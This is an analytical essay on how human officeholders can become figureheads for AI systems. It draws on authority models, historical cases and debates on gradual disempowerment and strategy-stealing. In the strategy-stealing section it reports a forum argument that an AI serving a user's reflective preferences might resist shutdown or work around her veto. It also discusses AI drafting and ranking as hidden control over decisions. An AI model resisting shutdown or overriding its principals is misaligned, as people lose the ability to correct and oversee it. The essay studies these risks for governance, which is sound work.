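# Human officeholders as figureheads for AI decisions

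## What it means to hold an office without deciding

A figurehead holds an office and the legal right to make certain decisions, while someone or something else actually makes them. Constitutional monarchs are the familiar example. AI has made a newer kind possible, in which a human officeholder signs what an AI system has decided. Most countries reserve most public offices, judgeships and company directorships for humans, but these rules mainly determine who may sign a decision, and do much less to restrict where the facts, draft and recommendation behind it come from.

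A mayor might sign 200 decisions a year, including building permits, contracts, appointments and a budget. For each one, an AI system assembles the file, drafts the order and recommends a course of action. The mayor reads as much as she has time for and then signs. She keeps all her legal power, since she can refuse any of the decisions and none takes effect without her signature, but that doesn't settle whether she decides anything.

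Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board they elect, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. A country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for management decisions, extends the distinction to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the final sign-off.

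We call a figurehead a "front" if they conceal who is really deciding, and a "declared stand-in" if they take the post while openly promising to act as an AI system directs.

### Counting what the office decides

Suppose the mayor loses the next election to a man who disagrees with her about nearly everything. If he would have signed 190 of the same 200 papers, the choice of mayor affects only ten of them. This example illustrates counterfactual influence, which is how much outcomes would change if the officeholder wanted something different.

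Political theorists have long measured power in this way. *Power and luck* (2012) reports that the philosopher Brian Barry called power "an inherently counterfactual notion" and separated it from luck. For Barry, luck is how likely you are to get your way if you make no effort, and decisiveness is how much your effort adds to that likelihood. If the 190 papers happen to suit the mayor, she would get her way on 95 per cent of the year's business by signing everything unread, and her own effort adds the other five points. Her successor signs the same 190, perhaps because he cannot show what is wrong with them, but dislikes most of the results. He has the same five points of decisiveness and much worse luck. So an officeholder's satisfaction with the results is poor evidence that she controls them.

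Many of the 190 may be papers that no mayor could lawfully refuse, such as a permit for a building that meets every condition in the code. A low count therefore shows that the office decides little, but not what decides the rest. We can find that out by keeping the mayor and changing the system. If a system with different priorities would have led her to sign something different in 120 of the 190 cases, then the real authority over those 120 lies with the system or whoever set it up. The building code and similar rules decide the other 70.

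Holding "the same 200 papers" fixed raises a harder problem, because an AI system that has learned what the mayor likes will write drafts to please her, and it would have written other drafts for her successor. Each of them might then sign nearly everything, yet the city would look quite different under the two. The comparison would miss most of the mayor's influence, which reaches the outcome through the drafts. Work on voting power has met a similar difficulty. Beisbart and Bovens (2009) say in *How to make a difference* that a voter has the opportunity to make a difference if a different vote would have meant a different outcome. They note that philosophers have read such counterfactuals in several ways, and they favour a reading that traces causal connections. For an office, that means tracing how the holder's wishes affected the system's choice of what to draft.

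Nor are papers equal in weight. If one of the ten is the budget, the mayor decides a good deal.

### Deference, standing in and concealed direction

An officeholder may make only ten decisions out of 200, or none, for quite different reasons. The most ordinary is habit. The advice is usually good and checking it takes time, so the checks become less thorough without anyone planning it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams that include AI systems, warns that a human checkpoint can become ceremonial, particularly under automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The person at the checkpoint may then be blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

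Open standing-in is deliberate and public. The mayor tells voters before the election that she will sign whatever the system recommends, as a few real candidates have already promised to do. Concealed direction is also deliberate, but voters believe they have elected someone who will use her own judgment, while a donor or a company that runs the AI system tells her what to sign.

The successor test cannot distinguish these arrangements, since all of them can produce the same count. They differ in what the officeholder must do to stop. A mayor who merely defers can start reading the files at any time, while a declared stand-in has to break a public promise. For a front, the consequences depend on the hidden party's hold over her, which may be a salary, a contract or a threat.

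Secrecy alone does not make an officeholder a front, though outsiders may find it hard to see the difference. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that any judge can choose to consult an AI system while drafting an opinion and may have no duty to disclose it. A judge who silently follows such advice is not under hidden control, but the parties to the case still cannot tell whose reasoning they have received.

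Here, an AI system "decides" only in the sense that the outcome changes when its output changes and does not change when the officeholder's wishes do. A scoring rule that determines which grant applications reach the mayor's desk decides in this sense, though it has no will. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally that a machine need not be conscious or hostile to have dangerous effects. In their view, words such as desire and ambition can obscure the causal question, which concerns the objectives a system pursues, the actions open to it and the practical opportunities to intervene. The human subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's theory may recommend a project because it helps his career. An AI system has no career, but it can still steer the mayor away from what she wants if its designers gave it a poor measure of a good decision.

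### Bagehot's monarch and Weber's dilettante

People held titles without control long before computers existed. The English journalist Walter Bagehot described this in *The English Constitution*, a series of essays first published between 1865 and 1867. He argued that old constitutions have "dignified" parts, which win and keep the population's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. The Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister headed the efficient part. The government's outward form had stayed the same for generations while its inner workings changed, and people still described it in words that had once been true.

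Bagehot criticised the practical men who regarded the dignified parts of a constitution as useless. A constitution must first gain authority and then use it, and in his view the dignified parts supply the loyalty that the efficient parts use. He also noted that the Crown had kept some real choice. William IV had made Lord Melbourne head of the Whig party when Melbourne was only one of several rivals, and Bagehot thought that the death of the serving prime minister, Lord Palmerston, might well leave the Queen free to choose between two or three statesmen. Even the efficient head of government had less freedom than his title implied, because Parliament and the nation had largely settled who must sit in his cabinet, and he mostly decided who got which post. An officeholder can therefore have narrow authority without being a figurehead.

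Bagehot explains what a nominal office is good for, but the German sociologist Max Weber, on whom Aghion and Tirole drew for their theory, better explains how its holder loses control. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), Weber wrote that the political "master" is always a dilettante facing an expert when he deals with trained officials, whether the master is the people, a parliament, an elected president or an absolute monarch. The absolute monarch was in a sense the worst placed, because he depended on the bureaucracy alone for information. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. A constitutional king could often do more, because public criticism of the administration gave him another way to learn what his experts were doing.

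Weber's officials had careers and interests of their own, and they kept secrets to protect their position. An AI system may have none of these motives and still leave the mayor in Frederick's place if it is her only source of facts. But people who write about dependence on AI could make more use of Weber's caution that being indispensable is not the same as having power. If it were, he observed, slaves would have held power in every economy that ran on their labour. A city hall that could not get through a week without its AI system is dependent on it, but the system may still not control the choices made there.

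Weber can also be read more hopefully. If the elected master is weak because she is an amateur, an AI system that answers to her alone could strengthen her by helping her question the permanent officials. Schneier and Sanders take a similar view of legislatures. An AI system under a legislator's exclusive control could help him turn his principles into the technical language of a bill without relying on lobbyists. But if legislative offices use AI mainly to write down what the party leadership or a powerful interest group wants, they hand their own power to the centre. The mayor's ten papers could become forty or none, depending largely on who configures the system.

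### Nominal sovereignty

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from single offices to whole states. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought, which obliges them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that its importance is easy to miss because these systems have always depended on people.

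They trace the state's dependence on its citizens through taxes, soldiers and police, and the law. If AI systems produce most of the taxable output, a government has less reason to maintain its citizens' skills. If machines do the policing, no human officer can refuse an order. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, people may struggle to deal with it directly. Elections would continue and politicians would ostensibly make the decisions, but they would rely on AI systems for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is. In the milder version of the scenario, people still vote and hold sovereignty in name, but high-level decisions no longer depend on citizens or even on politicians. In the harsher version, the state stops serving human interests altogether. Competition between states, lower costs and better services are enough to drive each step in both versions,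 without any plot by the machines.

In terms of the mayor example, the count falls from ten towards zero in one office after another, while every office remains and its holder still signs.

The argument is a reasoned scenario, and nobody has yet measured the trend it describes. Its best historical support comes from rentier states, governments that live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. On this account, such states become more autonomous from the people they govern, but humans still staff them, so the comparison supports only part of the claim. The argument also relies on human officials' ability to apply a rule with discretion or decline to carry it out. Weber gives some grounds to doubt how strong this check is. He wrote that a rationally ordered bureaucracy works for anybody who gains control of it, and that an occupying enemy needs to change only the top officials.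 And when officials did use their discretion against Frederick, the serfs suffered. The state's dependence on taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance seems to be the stronger part of the argument.

People can delegate decisions without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that they may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss of power becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it. For the mayor, that depends on whether the city can change its supplier, whether anyone on the staff can still put a file together by hand, and whether the council would pay for it. Current practice looks like an early stage. Schneier and Sanders report that by the end of 2024 a fifth of staff in US state legislatures used AI and another two fifths were considering it.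 They conclude that people are already governed with AI but will not be fully governed by it any time soon.

### Why the post itself matters

Money and computing power can secure research, advertising, lawyers and staff, but they cannot directly secure a post that only a human may hold. An AI system with an enormous budget could not take the oath as a judge, and a company that owned every data centre in the country would still need a person to sign as mayor. Reserved offices therefore appear to be an asset that only people can own. This matters for arguments that assume influence follows resources, such as the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people can keep their share of influence by copying whatever an AI does with its resources.

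How much protection the asset gives depends on what the law withholds, which is the post itself. The police enforce the mayor's order because she signed it, and they do not ask who drafted it. Whoever steers what she signs therefore benefits from the obedience that Bagehot traced to the dignified parts of government, without having to win it. They still need her, though, and she keeps the legal right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed superior also has that right, but she approves the proposal because she fears that an alternative she chose herself would turn out worse.

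## Why officeholders stop checking a good adviser

An officeholder who signs a proposal because her own choice might turn out worse is making a calculation. Aghion and Tirole describe it in a short mathematical model in which nobody is lazy, deceived or biased. The superior checks her adviser's work as long as the benefit justifies the effort, and the benefit is smaller when the adviser is better.

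### The model step by step

The mayor (the principal) and her adviser (the agent) are choosing among at least three projects that look identical at first. The mayor's best project would bring her a gain of B. The adviser's best project may or may not be the same one. At least one project is so bad that neither of them would pick blindly. If no project goes ahead, both get zero.

The mayor can investigate the projects, and with probability E she learns what each would bring her. Otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser also investigates, and succeeds with probability e. When his preferred project goes ahead, the mayor gains αB on average. The number α (alpha), called the congruence between them, measures how well his preferred project serves her aims. It equals 1 if he always proposes what she would have chosen herself, and is close to 0 if his proposals are worth almost nothing to her.

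A mayor who has learned the payoffs picks her own best project, whatever the adviser proposes, and gains B. If she has learned nothing but the adviser has, she signs his proposal, because αB is better than the zero she would get by refusing. If both have failed, nothing happens. Her average payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. The adviser has real authority when he knows the answer and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

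Putting numbers in requires a definite cost. Suppose that g(E) is cE²/2, so that c measures how hard she finds checking, and each further bit of certainty costs more than the one before. When a check succeeds she gets B, but she could have expected αeB anyway by relying on the adviser. Checking therefore gains her B(1 − αe) per unit of E and costs her cE at the margin, and she stops where these are equal:

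E = B(1 − αe)/c

Relying on the adviser is worth αeB to her, so when αe is close to 1, she has almost no reason to check anything herself.

### A better adviser, worked through

Suppose B and c are both 1, and the mayor has a middling adviser who finds an answer half the time (e = 0.5) and whose proposals are worth 60 per cent of her own best option (α = 0.6). Her best choice is E = 0.70, which gives the adviser real authority of 0.15 and the mayor a payoff of 0.545. Out of 200 papers a year, she works out 140 herself and signs 30 on the adviser's recommendation. The other 30 lapse because neither of them has found an option worth backing.

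Now suppose an AI system replaces the adviser. It nearly always finds an answer (e = 0.99), and its proposals suit her well (α = 0.9). Her best E drops to 0.109, the adviser's real authority rises to 0.88, and her payoff rises to 0.897. She works out 22 papers herself, signs 176 on the system's recommendation, and lets two lapse.

The officeholder has lost control of most of her office and is much better off. Her payoff depends on results and effort, not on whether she makes the decisions. About two thirds of her gain comes from doing less work, and the rest comes from better results.

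Suppose next that α falls to 0.5, perhaps because the supplier retrains the system or a donor influences its priorities, and the mayor doesn't notice. She keeps checking at the old rate, and her payoff drops to 0.544, almost exactly what she had with the middling adviser. If she had noticed, she would have raised E to 0.505 and her payoff would have been 0.62. Noticing would have prevented less than a quarter of the loss, because most of it comes from having a worse adviser, which she can't fix by reading more files.

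She would probably notice the change within the year. Aghion and Tirole describe a special case in which only two projects matter and α is the chance that the holder and the adviser favour the same one. In that case she would disagree with the system on about two of the 22 papers she works out when α is 0.9, and on about eleven when it is 0.5. She would miss the change mainly if her checks were not a fair sample. If she always opens the large contracts, and the system has become less faithful on permits, she learns little from 22 reassuring results. An outsider who counted only her refusals might also misread them. Her override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that she changes, would rise from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the outsider could conclude that the mayor had become more careful.

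### Better advice and worse decisions

The voters don't benefit from the effort the mayor saves, so only the quality of the decisions matters to them. That quality is E + (1 − E)αe, which in this example equals 1 − αe + (αe)². It is 1 when the adviser is useless, because the mayor then does everything herself. It falls to 0.75 when αe is 0.5, then rises back to 1 for a perfect adviser. As αe rises from 0 to 0.5, the city's decisions get steadily worse even though the mayor keeps becoming better off.

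The dip in decision quality occurs only if the mayor is good at her job. If c is 2 or more, she learns so little on her own that every improvement in the adviser also improves the decisions. So people who want her to keep reading the files are in effect assuming that she reads them well.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the same model to a workplace, with an employer in place of the voters and a worker in place of the mayor. The employer decides whether the worker or an AI gets the final word, and the AI identifies the best option with some probability at no running cost. The worker's effort falls as the AI becomes more reliable, whoever has the final word, and it falls further when the AI has it. In their worked example, an employer whose worker shares her aims completely does worse by adding an imperfect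 AI than by relying on the worker alone. A perfect AI would still be worth having, and the employer would give it the final word. If the AI is imperfect, an employer may prefer a less reliable one, or even one whose choices the worker dislikes, because it keeps the worker trying.

An experiment suggests that people put less effort into checking a better adviser. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The applicants' records came from an OECD survey that had tested their mathematics, so he could mark each judgment right or wrong. He randomly assigned the recruiters a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the high-performing AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one, who spent longer on each résumé and were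 less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically.

The result came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weak AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when using the high-quality AI. Experience alone therefore does not ensure that people keep checking a good adviser. In Dell'Acqua's model, a person makes the effort to look carefully only when the machine's signal leaves her in enough doubt. As the machine becomes more precise, she does so less often, and the pair's accuracy first falls and then rises, as in the mayor's case.

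A mayor who has to defend a contract in public has more at stake than the recruiters reviewing résumés in the experiment, and in the model higher stakes (a larger B) raise E. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people put in less effort when they know their adviser is good, but weaker evidence of how much less an elected official would put in.

### What makes checking more expensive

Checking is also harder when the officeholder has more else to do. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who divides one stock of attention among several identical subordinates. With the quadratic cost used here, a mayor who would learn the best option 70 per cent of the time when overseeing one department would learn it 7 per cent of the time in each of ten. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on handing tasks to AI agents, discusses the same problem of span of control, in this case how many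 agents a human expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

Keeping a boss too busy to interfere can benefit a firm, because human subordinates work harder when they don't expect to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole remark that she might do better still by promising to spend her time on something else, such as golf, but that nobody would believe the promise. The benefit disappears with an AI system that puts the same work into a proposal whether or not anyone will read it.

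Urgency has a similar effect. If the superior can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, she loses a day of the project's benefits for each day she spends checking. If the horizon is short, she makes only a cursory check, and if α is high enough, she signs without checking. Company directors who wait for the annual report before taking an interest usually have no choice but to approve it. An adviser may gain by delivering a proposal late if the superior would dislike it, although she may learn to treat lateness as a warning.

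An AI adviser's explanations may not make its advice easier to check. In the model, a subordinate helps his superior investigate only if he gains more from her being well informed than from getting his own way, so he keeps quiet when their aims differ widely, which is when she most needs the help. An AI system need not have this motive to keep quiet, but *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines.

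Loss of skill is probably the most serious of these harms, because the officeholder hardly notices it. Suppose that after some years of signing, the mayor and her staff find checking twice as hard, so c rises from 1 to 2. The last two columns show her payoffs before and after this change.

| Situation | Her chance of knowing her best option (c = 1) | Adviser's real authority (c = 1) | Her payoff (c = 1) | Her payoff (c = 2) |
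|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling adviser (e = 0.5, α = 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.545 | 0.42 |
| Excellent adviser (e = 0.99, α = 0.9) | 0.109 | 0.88 | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| α falls to 0.5, she doesn't notice | 0.109 | 0.88 | 0.544 | 0.52 |
| α falls to 0.5, she notices and adjusts | 0.505 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| No adviser | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

While she has the excellent adviser, losing half her skill leaves her 0.003 worse off. If the adviser disappears, the same loss leaves her 0.25 worse off, which is half of what she could once have achieved alone. Nothing in her ordinary working year would warn her of this. She already checks only about 11 per cent of the papers successfully, and with the higher c that falls to about 5 per cent. She then gets less practice, which may push c up again. A successor inherits the higher c along with the staff, but did not benefit from the years of saved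 effort.

Aghion and Tirole treat the difficulty of checking as fixed, so this downward spiral is an addition to their model, and the evidence for it here is thin. Dell'Acqua mentions in passing that over-delegation can erode skills, but his experiment measured attention on a single task and could not show whether ability declines over years. The arithmetic requires only a modest version of the claim, though, because losing an unused skill does no harm until somebody needs it.

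### What the model leaves out

The worked example holds the adviser's competence fixed. In the full model, a subordinate puts in less effort when his superior checks more, because his own proposals then decide the outcome less often. A mayor with human staff therefore has a reason to check less that a mayor with an AI system mostly lacks. The example also makes certainty too easy to reach. Aghion and Tirole assume that the last step towards certainty takes more effort than any gain could justify, whereas the example's quadratic cost function allows a mayor without an adviser to know her best option every time. Her payoff of 0.50 and the city's perfect score in that case are therefore too high.

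Learning is all or nothing in the model, but real officials may read half a file, form an impression and sign. A partial check like this can make them more confident without making them better informed.

Restricting α to values above zero matters more, because it means the adviser's favourite project never harms the superior, so she always prefers signing to refusing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that α might sometimes be very negative, and give this as a reason for not handing over formal authority. The mayor who keeps checking at her old rate would be worse off than with no adviser once α fell below 0.45. At −0.5 her payoff would be about −0.34, so each year of signing would leave her further from her aims than if the office had been empty.

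Even an ignorant superior has some leverage if one of the possible proposals would hurt her. She can refuse to sign until the adviser proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only if he can prove it and refusing would hurt her less than a bad decision would.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance. A superior with many subordinates may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. She approves some proposals even though she knows she would prefer another option, so as not to discourage the people who prepare the next one. Her signature looks the same as that of a superior who has read nothing. To find out who has real authority, Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit and how often superiors overrule subordinates, adjusting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to lose. They also suggest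 looking at whom people in the organisation court. If property developers start inviting the software supplier to lunch instead of the mayor, they presumably think the supplier has the real authority.

### If the adviser serves her faithfully

A mayor who lets a trusted deputy handle permits has delegated the work without becoming a figurehead, and nobody would think better of her for doing it herself. The same argument can be made for relying on an AI system. If α and e were both 1, she could sign every paper unread and get the decisions she would have made after thorough study. Aghion and Tirole recommend formal delegation for decisions that matter little to the superior or where she can trust the agent. The law prevents the mayor from giving an AI system her formal authority, so she gives it the real authority and continues to sign the decisions herself.

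This objection is correct for some mayors, but the value of α does not show which ones. An α of 0.9 may reflect a mayor's influence over the system or only luck, in Barry's sense, and her payoff is the same either way. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but mention in a note that a superior might raise it through recruitment, training, career paths and rules about what subordinates may do. The equivalent tools for an AI system are its training, instructions and settings. A mayor who controls these governs through them, but she merely agrees with the results if the supplier or the party headquarters controls them.

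The most ambitious version of the objection comes from a debate about AI and the long-run future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) assumed that for any strategy an AI with its own aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a matching strategy to gain about as much. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain symmetrical games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it.

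Both sides compete for "flexible influence", the ability to affect the future in whatever way one later chooses. Money, computing power and public office are examples. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* calls it "power". On that account, humanity holds all of it today and can lose it only by giving some up irreversibly, which people who want to keep it would do only by mistake.

People would not have to match an AI's skill, since their own AI systems could gather influence for them. In the discussion under his post, Christiano contrasted an instruction to start a car company with an instruction to make money and ensure that the owner stays in control of the company and its profits. Similarly, the mayor could end up deciding no papers at all while her power grew, provided her system kept that power ready for her to use. Christiano proposed assuming this for the sake of argument, and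 his post described many ways it might fail.

Reserving offices for humans gives them less power relative to AI than it seems to, since in the worked example the system gained real authority over 176 of the 200 papers just by giving good advice.

### Short-term wishes and considered ones

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano on the AI Alignment Forum, saw a basic conflict in the plan. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences must also respect her mistakes, and it will lose ground to a rival that plans without that limit. One such mistake is rejecting a subtle strategy because she doesn't understand it. Suppose the mayor's system recommends an unpopular reform in her first year because it will protect her position in the fourth, and she refuses because she can't see the point. If the system obeys, she falls behind an opponent whose adviser isn't limited in this way, but if it works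 around her, she is no longer making the decision.

Christiano, defending the assumption, answered that he meant the preferences a person would have on reflection. He wrote that a user can't even tell whether she is in control of the situation, so her wish to stay in control has to refer to what she would conclude if she understood the situation better. If this is true of users in general, an officeholder's sincere belief that she is in charge is no evidence that she is.

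Wei Dai suspected that "short-term preferences" meant very narrow wishes in arguments about safety and much broader ones in arguments about keeping up with rivals. Another participant, riceissa, objected that a user today would disagree about many things with the same user after long reflection, so an AI that served the reflective user would often make the present one unhappy. Christiano did not expect this of an AI that was well calibrated and understood people well enough to follow their discussion. He thought that if such an AI ever refused correction, it should be right on average. He also conceded that reflection could go wrong and produce a selfish person whose values opposed those of the present one.

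According to a later comment in the thread, if the AI believes that its user's considered preference is to leave it running, it will apparently resist her when she tries to shut it down. The reply was that "shut down" and "remain in control" also have to mean what the user would take them to mean on reflection.

This may be a reasonable answer for a private user who wants her affairs to go well, but it works badly for a public office. The law gives effect to the refusal that the mayor actually makes, and the voters chose her for the opinions she had during the campaign. They don't know what views she would reach after long reflection, and they cannot vote her out for them. A system that worked around her veto because she would eventually approve might serve her aims perfectly, with an α of 1 by her own considered standard, but she would still be a figurehead because the system would be making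 her decisions.

### When both sides have the same moves

Critics have since pointed out a different weakness, which remains even if the adviser is entirely faithful. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* presents a small game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins and nothing if both lose. B gets 3 points for winning and nothing otherwise. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

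B would press, because a 60 per cent chance of 3 points is worth 1.8 and an even chance only 1.5. A can foresee this. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A. Passing is worth 1.2, because B will then press and A gets 2 points if B wins. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once, despite having the same moves as B and going first. The strategy-stealing proof applies only to contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and here both can lose together.

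A defender replied in the same discussion that the contest would mostly be of the required kind if people had almost entirely solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue intended aims. People who care chiefly about the far future mainly want long-run resources, whose total is roughly fixed. The critic pointed to wars, and to races in which rivals use up much of what they own to gain a larger share. The defender thought such waste would probably be small, but had not examined the question closely.

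A's predicament in the dispute over the resources of distant galaxies is also familiar in city halls. Suppose that a mayor would accept her opponent's budget rather than leave the city without one, but her opponent would rather have no budget than accept hers. He has the stronger bargaining position, and a perfectly loyal adviser would have to tell her so. A faithful AI system can help her negotiate from her own position, but that position may be weak.

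### When she cannot test the adviser or manage without it

The delegation argument holds only if α is high, and the mayor needs some way of knowing that it is. *Behavioural feasible set* cites later economic theory, in which delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they can be misaligned in other ways. It predicts that this will change as agents begin to act for many different people and organisations, whose aims the person relying on the agents may not know.

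The mayor can find out whether permits go out on time and whether the budget adds up. It is much harder to establish whether the city has become a better place to grow old in, and she may have left office before anyone can say. A recognised exception to the strategy-stealing assumption is that AI systems are easier to build for goals that are easy to check. An adviser will therefore tend to be most faithful on the matters where she can measure its faithfulness, so her tests will make α look higher than it is, and reading more files of the same kind won't correct the error.

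She also needs to be able to take the work back. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse his decisions afterwards, but only with great disruption. Impeachment is one of their examples. The superior steps in only when the agent's decisions do more harm than reversing them would, and tolerates any lesser harm. An officeholder whose city depends on an AI system may therefore tolerate a lot of harm before she steps in.

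The table shows how weak her position can become. After α has fallen to 0.5 and she has noticed, she gets 0.62 with the system and 0.50 without it, so she keeps it. Once her own skills have declined, the figures are 0.56 and 0.25, which gives her even more reason to keep it. In the model, any adviser with an α above zero is better than none, as long as she knows what α is. A supplier who understood this could turn the system a long way towards his own purposes before she had reason to cancel the contract. Only a rival supplier, or staff who can still do the work, would limit him.

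The mayor can stop checking without making an obvious mistake. Each reduction in checking was right given what she knew, but she didn't consider how it would affect her own future ability to check. Christiano had a related worry that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", which he counted as another way strategy-stealing fails.

A mayor is still delegating when she defers to the system if she can test it on papers she chooses, change its instructions and run the office without it for a while. She may then sign 176 papers unread and be no more a figurehead than any other busy executive. Without those abilities, she is relying on α not having changed since she last had reason to be confident of it. Her 22 checks also help less than the model implies. In the model, E stands for knowledge she gains by her own investigation, but if the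 files she opens come from the system she is testing, it has influenced those 22 decisions too.

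## Selecting the facts and writing the draft

Someone who chooses which papers reach an officeholder and writes the reply for her to sign can settle a matter without any legal power to decide it. Ming China (1368–1644) is a well-documented example. The first Ming emperor abolished the most powerful post below the throne, and the secretaries who drafted replies for his successors acquired much of that post's power.

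### Draft replies in Ming China

The Hongwu Emperor, who founded the dynasty, feared that the chancellor, who headed the civil service, could threaten the throne. In 1380 he executed the chancellor Hu Weiyong on accusations of treason, abolished the post and had the six ministries report directly to him. He thus took over both the chancellor's authority and his paperwork. Two years later he brought in scholars from the Hanlin Academy, which did literary work for the court, to help with the paperwork.

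These grand secretaries ranked well below the ministers whose business they handled, although emperors usually gave them grander titles as well. From the reign of the Xuande Emperor (1425–1435), every memorial (a written report or request to the throne) from the ministries had to pass through their office. They read it, decided how the emperor should respond and pasted a draft reply to its front. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write a different answer. Some senior grand secretaries came to dominate the government as the chancellors had.

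*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a paper on AI in government, quotes the claim in the dynasty's official history that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected. Scholars compiled that history under the next dynasty, and the claim is exaggerated, because emperors sometimes disagreed with a draft. But an emperor who rejected a draft still needed someone to write the answer. According to mingtombs.eu's *Enemies of the State?*, a popular history, the Xuande Emperor let the palace eunuchs' Directorate of Ceremonial decide such cases for him. He also founded a school for eunuchs, whom the first emperor had wanted to keep illiterate.

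According to Samurai Archives, which draws on the work of the historian Ray Huang, eunuchs had become the emperor's indispensable personal secretaries by the middle of the dynasty. They brought him the memorials, presented the day's business and handled his replies, so they could settle at least some matters in his name. It is much less certain how many of the red-ink approvals they wrote themselves, and how many of those the emperor had seen.

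An episode from the 1620s suggests how far this could go. An edict written in the emperor's voice rebuked the grand secretary Wei Guangwei for a memorial he had sent. According to the account published by UC San Diego, the frightened secretary begged a colleague to explain things on his behalf, which somewhat calmed the eunuch Wei Zhongxian. Aghion and Tirole advised looking at whom people court, and here a senior official who had officially offended the emperor needed to placate a eunuch.

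### The same steps in an AI system

An AI system that prepares decisions usually retrieves documents, ranks them, summarises the best ones and writes a draft. Suppose the mayor must decide whether to renew a waste-collection contract, and the city holds 300 documents about the contractor. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, software turns the question and each document into a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It compares each document's list with the question's and passes the 20 closest documents to a language model, which writes a two-page summary and a draft renewal.

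One of the 300 documents is a resident's complaint about lorries outside her window at four in the morning. She doesn't mention the contract or its terms, so her letter ranks 45th and isn't among the 20 documents the system summarizes. The mayor can check the draft against the summary, and the summary against the 20 documents, and everything will match. The mayor would have to search the other 280 to find the letter, which is the work the system was supposed to save her. Niu compares this to censorship without a censor, because nobody suppressed the letter and the mayor still can't tell that it is missing.

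A Ming emperor who suspected his secretaries of ambition could set the eunuchs to watch them. The ranking software has no ambition, but its mistakes are more uniform. A prejudiced secretary distorts the business of one court, but if the software ranks complaints in everyday language below reports in official language, it will do so in every file, in every city that bought the same product. However, the city can test the software in ways that no emperor could test a secretary. It can add a document that ought to reach the mayor and see whether it does, or run the same question again with different settings.

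Writing the draft gives the AI a second advantage. The mayor can approve the draft by signing it, but to reject it, the mayor has to go back to the records, work out a different answer and have somebody write it. Niu describes this as a tax on refusal, and adds that fluent, well-formatted text makes a draft look more reliable than it is.

### What a veto is worth

The standard model comes from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which studies public agencies that put spending proposals to the voters. One side makes a proposal, and the other can only accept or reject it. If the other side rejects it, a known fallback takes effect. The mayor in this model knows everything and can still end up with a result she dislikes, whereas in the adviser model she signs because she doesn't know which option is best.

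Suppose the proposal concerns the city's spending on computer systems, measured in millions above or below the amount the mayor wants. Her ideal is 0, the drafter's is 6, and each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. If she refuses, last year's budget continues, which is 1 million more than she wants. She will accept anything between −1 and 1, because nothing in that range is worse for her than last year's budget. The drafter proposes 1, and she signs it.

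Now suppose that refusing would let an old contract renew at 5 million above what she wants. She will accept anything between −5 and 5, so the drafter proposes 5 and gets it. Neither person's legal powers or opinions have changed, but the result is 4 million further from what she wants than before.

| Fallback if she refuses | What she will accept | What the drafter gets | How far her veto pulls the result from 6 |
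|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | −5 to 5 | 5 | 1 |
| −5 | −5 to 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | −8 to 8 | 6 | 0 |

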